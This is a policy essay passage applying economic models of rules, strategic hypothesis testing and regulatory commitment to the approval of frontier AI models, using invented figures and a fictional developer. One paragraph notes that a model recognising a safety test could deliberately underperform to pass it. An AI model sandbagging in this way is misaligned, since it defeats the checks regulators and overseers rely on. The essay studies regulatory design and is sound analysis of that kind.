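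The table sets out what outsiders can normally read under each regime.

| Regime | Criteria | Agreed plan | Results | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | General guidance | Often after approval, with parts blacked out | Detailed reviews after approval | Approval reviews; rejection letters since 2025 |
| US medical devices | General guidance and special controls, usually without pass marks | No, apart from parts of some change plans | Summaries of uneven quality | Summaries for many authorised devices; usually nothing for refusals |
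| US aircraft | General rules and special conditions | The certification basis, but not the detailed test plan | Mostly no | For special conditions and exemptions |
| US bank stress tests | Scenarios and, since October 2025, full models | None: all banks face the same models | Each bank's results | Explanations of the models and replies to comments |
| Chinese generative AI | Written pass marks, but not officials' own tests | No | A list of successful filings, without scores | No |
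| EU general-purpose AI | The law and the Code of Practice | None: the developer writes its own framework | Reports go to the AI Office; the public may get summaries | No approval decision to explain |
| California's frontier AI law | The law and each developer's framework | None: no regulator agrees to the tests | Developers' summaries of their risk assessments | No approval decision to explain |
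| US frontier model review | No: the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | No | No official results | No full explanation |

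## When does it pay to fix the standard in advance?

A test protocol takes a lot of work to write and little to reuse, so fixing one in advance is worthwhile only if enough AI systems go through it before it goes out of date. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards provides a simple way to work out how many are enough. It is less informative about how a company with something to hide responds to a test, which two later models address. One is about when a developer would apply with a product it knows is bad, and the other is about how much evidence a developer will gather when the regulator might keep asking for more.

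### How many models make a rule worthwhile?

Lawmakers work out the content of a rule once, while under a standard people have to work it out again for each case. Kaplow concludes that a rule costs more to create and less to apply. Let $w$ be the cost of writing a test protocol and $a$ the cost of applying it to one model. Let $n$ be the cost of negotiating and applying a separate standard for one model, and $m$ the number of models the protocol covers before someone has to replace it. If both approaches led to equally good decisions, the protocol would be cheaper when

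$$m(n-a)>w$$

Suppose a protocol costs $20 million to write and $0.5 million to apply to each model, a negotiation costs $3 million per model, and developers submit 12 models a year. These figures are invented. The protocol saves $2.5 million per model, so it has to cover more than eight models to pay for itself. It saves $30 million if it lasts a year, but only $15 million, less than it cost to write, if it lasts six months.

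A fixed test will also suit some models badly, and might block a safe model or miss a danger that a negotiated test would have caught. If this poorer fit costs an average of $1 million more per model, the saving drops to $1.5 million each, and even a protocol that lasts a year no longer pays for itself.

| How long the protocol lasts | Extra cost of poorer fit, per model | Total saving | Result after the $20 million writing cost |
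|---|---|---|---|
| One year | None | $30 million | $10 million better than negotiating |
| Six months | None | $15 million | $5 million worse |
| One year | $1 million | $18 million | $2 million worse |

The cost of poorer fit is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If a fixed test made a $10 billion accident more likely by 1 in 10,000 for each model, the expected cost would be $1 million per model, enough to reverse the answer. Nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model that precisely. Negotiation could also make an accident more likely, since a developer might talk its regulator out of a test that a protocol would have required.

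The calculation also assumes that every negotiation starts from nothing. In practice, a regulator can reuse what it agreed with earlier developers, as the FDA does with devices. If the first negotiation cost $3 million and each of the next 11 cost $2 million, the year's total would be $25 million. The protocol would cost $26 million to write and apply, so it would be $1 million more expensive even if it fitted every model.

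A published rule also lets people find out what it requires before they act. This advantage matters less here than in Kaplow's usual comparison, because a developer with a negotiated standard also knows the requirements before the decisive tests, though perhaps only after it has finished training.

For frontier AI, the hardest quantity to estimate is $m$, the number of models that a protocol will cover. A regulator that expected AISI's hacking tests to last a year would have overestimated $m$. It could improve its estimates by recording how long each retired test continued to separate dangerous models from safer ones, and what both sides spent on writing, negotiating and testing.

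Some requirements would last much longer than others. A rule that developers must report every attempt at a test, or must not change the model after testing begins, could stay useful for years, while a list of hacking tasks might not last six months. It therefore makes sense to do the calculation separately for each requirement, which will often mean fixing the procedures in advance and negotiating the tests.

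### When would a developer gamble on the test?

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a drug company that knows whether its drug works. The regulator doesn't know, so it requires a trial. Let $p$ be the chance that a worthless drug passes by luck, $R$ the profit from approval before subtracting the cost of the trial, and $C$ that cost. A company interested only in money will apply with a worthless drug if

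$$pR>C$$

In one example, a trial costs a company $10 million and a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a worthless drug returns $5 million on average, so the company would lose money by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, the average return is $50 million, so applying is profitable on average. If there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, effective drugs pass 80% of the time, and every company applies, 56% of the approved drugs will be worthless.

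The regulator has to keep $p$ below $C/R$ to make the gamble unprofitable, which means below 10% for the drug worth $100 million and below 1% for the one worth $1 billion. A single limit of 5% is stricter than necessary for the first drug and too lenient for the second.

Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's requirements, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. The table gives the average profit or loss from submitting a placebo.

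| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials positive | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

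The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab after one positive trial and one negative one. The figures assume unusually cheap trials and leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug. An earlier analysis by Tetenov, which Bates and colleagues cite, found that a false-pass rate as high as 15% would still deter cheating for an average drug. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how many companies would submit a placebo.

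An AI developer could face much cheaper tests for a comparable profit. Suppose Halyard, the fictional hacking company, knows its model is unsafe, can have it tested for $1 million, and expects a profit of $2 billion if the model passes. To make this gamble unprofitable, the regulator would need a false-pass rate below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. At 5%, the gamble would be worth $99 million on average. Halyard would also have a strong incentive to try again after a failure, which makes the earlier problem of repeated attempts worse.

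The regulator can also demand more runs of a test when each run is cheap. Halyard's safety case relied on twelve failed runs, which a model with a 22% success rate could produce by luck. The chance that such a model would fail 31 runs in a row is below 0.05%. The extra 19 runs would cost about $3,200 at the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost AISI. But extra runs only protect against luck. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms could still fail all 31.

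The model fits AI worst here. In a well-run drug trial, random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often any worthless drug will appear to work. AI safety tests have no equivalent. A regulator could try to measure the false-pass rate by deliberately training unsafe models and counting how many pass. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%, it would need to test about 6,000 independent unsafe models and see all of them fail. With 60 models, it could show only that the rate was below about 5%. The deliberately unsafe models might also be easier to catch than real ones.

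The regulator would also need to know the developer's testing costs and likely profit, and whether developers can tell when their own models are unsafe. Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows its product's quality, and acknowledge that drug companies seldom do. A test that makes it unprofitable to submit a model known to be unsafe does not deter a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe.

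For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't relax the test too far for a developer that expects little profit. A drug with few buyers can harm only the people who take it, but a criminal could do a lot of damage with an AI model that earned its developer almost nothing.

Strict tests can also keep out good products, because companies may not submit them if passing would be too expensive or uncertain. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) account for these missing products in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, using a model in which companies also choose the size of the trial and the regulator knows their revenue and costs. They found that the usual 5% threshold fitted median revenues in three large groups of drugs fairly well, but that companies are more easily deterred from submitting products with high costs and small markets. A small AI company with a safe model could be in that position. Raising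 $C$ with a large application fee would discourage Halyard from gambling, but it could also keep the small company out.

### Letting the developer choose its test

A regulator could offer several tests at different prices and learn something from which one the developer chooses. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, 2025) show how to design such a menu when companies have different private beliefs about their products.

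Suppose, again with invented figures, that two companies would each earn $100 million from approval. The confident company thinks there is a 10% chance that its product is bad, and the doubtful one thinks there is a 60% chance. A good product passes the ordinary test 80% of the time and the strict test 56% of the time. A bad product passes the ordinary test 5% of the time and the strict test 1% of the time. If both tests cost the same, both companies will choose the ordinary one. The regulator therefore sets the total price at $27 million for the ordinary test and $10 million for the strict one.

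| Test | Price | Confident company's average profit | Doubtful company's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $27 million | $45.5 million | $8 million |
| Strict | $10 million | $40.5 million | $13 million |

The confident company pays extra for the ordinary test because its product will probably benefit from the higher pass rate, while the doubtful company accepts the strict test. Each reveals its belief by choosing what is best for itself, and the product more likely to be bad faces the strict test. Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator can build a menu like this for any mix of companies, as long as it controls the price, the pass mark and the reward.

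The regulator can publish the menu beforehand and offer it to everyone, so the menu is a prescribed standard that still adapts to what each developer knows. It would be more consistent than private negotiation and fit individual products better than a single test. The main difficulty is that an AI regulator normally has little control over what a developer earns from approval, and when rewards are fixed, a menu can separate companies only for some kinds of test and some ranges of belief. Shi and colleagues also assume that a company can influence its result only by deciding whether to take part, whereas an AI developer can train its model on similar questions.

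A regulator has some control over the reward if it can limit how widely a developer releases a model. Bates and colleagues propose a licence whose value rises with the strength of the evidence. The developer can choose any licence whose average value for a worthless product is no more than the cost of the trial. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that builds up over time, where the developer can stop collecting it at any point.

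They score the evidence so that a worthless product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose entering the scheme costs $10 million. The regulator could allow a limited release worth $50 million when the evidence reaches 10, and a wider one worth another $500 million when it reaches 100. For a worthless product, the average reward is at most

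$$\frac{50}{10}+\frac{500}{100}=10$$

in millions of dollars. The developer can't profit on average by submitting one, even if it picks the best moment to stop. This is a more precise version of the staged release in Halyard's negotiated plan. But the calculation only removes the developer's profit from bluffing. It doesn't limit the harm an unsafe model could do during the first stage.

### Why would a regulator limit its own choices?

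*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows why a regulator may do better by promising to approve once the evidence reaches a set level than by keeping the option to always ask for another study.

In the model, the company and the regulator start with the same belief about the chance that a product is good. The company pays for research, and both update their belief as the results become public. The company earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. It gives up if the product seems so unlikely to be good that more research isn't worth the cost.

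Let $G$ be the regulator's gain from approving a good product and $L$ its loss from approving a bad one. Approval breaks even when the chance that the product is good is

$$\hat q=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a bad approval does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator breaks even when a product has an 80% chance of being good. A company that can make a single final request for approval will stop its research at that point, because the regulator has no reason to refuse. The regulator gains nothing on average from products approved at that point.

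If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it will demand a higher standard of evidence, since the company pays for the research. The company expects this and gives up sooner when early results are disappointing, so some good products never reach the market. By committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, the regulator persuades the company to keep going. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this commitment leaves neither side worse off.

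The table illustrates this for 100 products, half of them good. The approval and stopping points are invented, but they come in the order the model predicts. The regulator gains 1 point for each good product it approves and loses 4 for each bad one.

| Arrangement | Approval point | Company gives up at | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Regulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
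| Company makes one final request | 80% | 25% | 73% | 18% | 0 |
| Regulator commits beforehand | 90% | 35% | 49% | 5% | 13.6 |
| Regulator can keep asking for more | 95% | 46% | 16% | 1% | 6.1 |

The regulator without a commitment approves the fewest bad products, but also loses most of the good ones. The size of the difference depends on the invented figures. If companies hardly changed their research plans in response to a tougher standard, a commitment would be worth much less.

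In Henry and Ottaviani's reading of US drug law, the FDA could keep asking for more evidence after 1938 and could commit to a standard after 1962. A commitment can still fail, as Amarin's agreement did when the agreed measure lost its credibility. In their model, research can change beliefs about the product, but not which measure of success is right. A real regulator needs an escape clause in case the agreed measure turns out to be wrong, but the easier the clause is to use, the less the commitment will encourage research.

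A regulator can commit to different standards for different companies. In the basic model, the best approval point depends on how promising the product looks at the start, which favours agreements about individual products, like the FDA's trial agreements, over a single rule for all. Both a uniform protocol and a negotiated standard that the regulator reliably honours can provide commitment.

Committing early can also mean being stricter. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that counts the company's profits and research costs as part of the public good. If approval is very profitable, companies may do too much expensive research on weak products, and the regulator does better to commit to a stricter standard than it would apply without committing. Large profits also call for a stricter test in Bates and colleagues' model, though there the purpose is to deter bluffing. Both results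 would apply to a frontier model that its developer expects to earn billions.

Another of their results favours industry. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society can do better by letting the company make its single final request, because the regulator otherwise demands too much evidence and ignores the company's losses. This is a weak argument for leaving frontier developers in charge, because it depends on the regulator having correctly valued the harm from a bad approval. If a catastrophe is possible, the break-even point could be far above 80%. It would be 99.9% if the loss were 999 times the gain.

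Frontier AI departs most from the assumption that everyone sees the research results. Henry and Ottaviani note that private results would lead to the same outcome if the company could prove them and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. But an AI developer can run thousands of tests in private and present the best ones. To use Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator would need a complete record of those tests, an estimate of how quickly further testing reduces uncertainty, and a comparison of the harm from a bad approval with the harm from delaying a good one. It would also need to know how often developers abandon safe AI models because they can't predict the standard. Stern's device study suggests that uncertainty about the standard causes delays, but it didn't count abandoned products.

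Approval is also irreversible in the basic model. Henry and Ottaviani point to their later work with Marco Loseto, in which a regulator can reverse an approval after seeing how the product performs. In June 2026, the US government got an AI model withdrawn within hours when the developer ran it on its own servers. It could not have done the same with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A regulator might therefore promise a more lenient standard for a model it can recall and a stricter one for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights.
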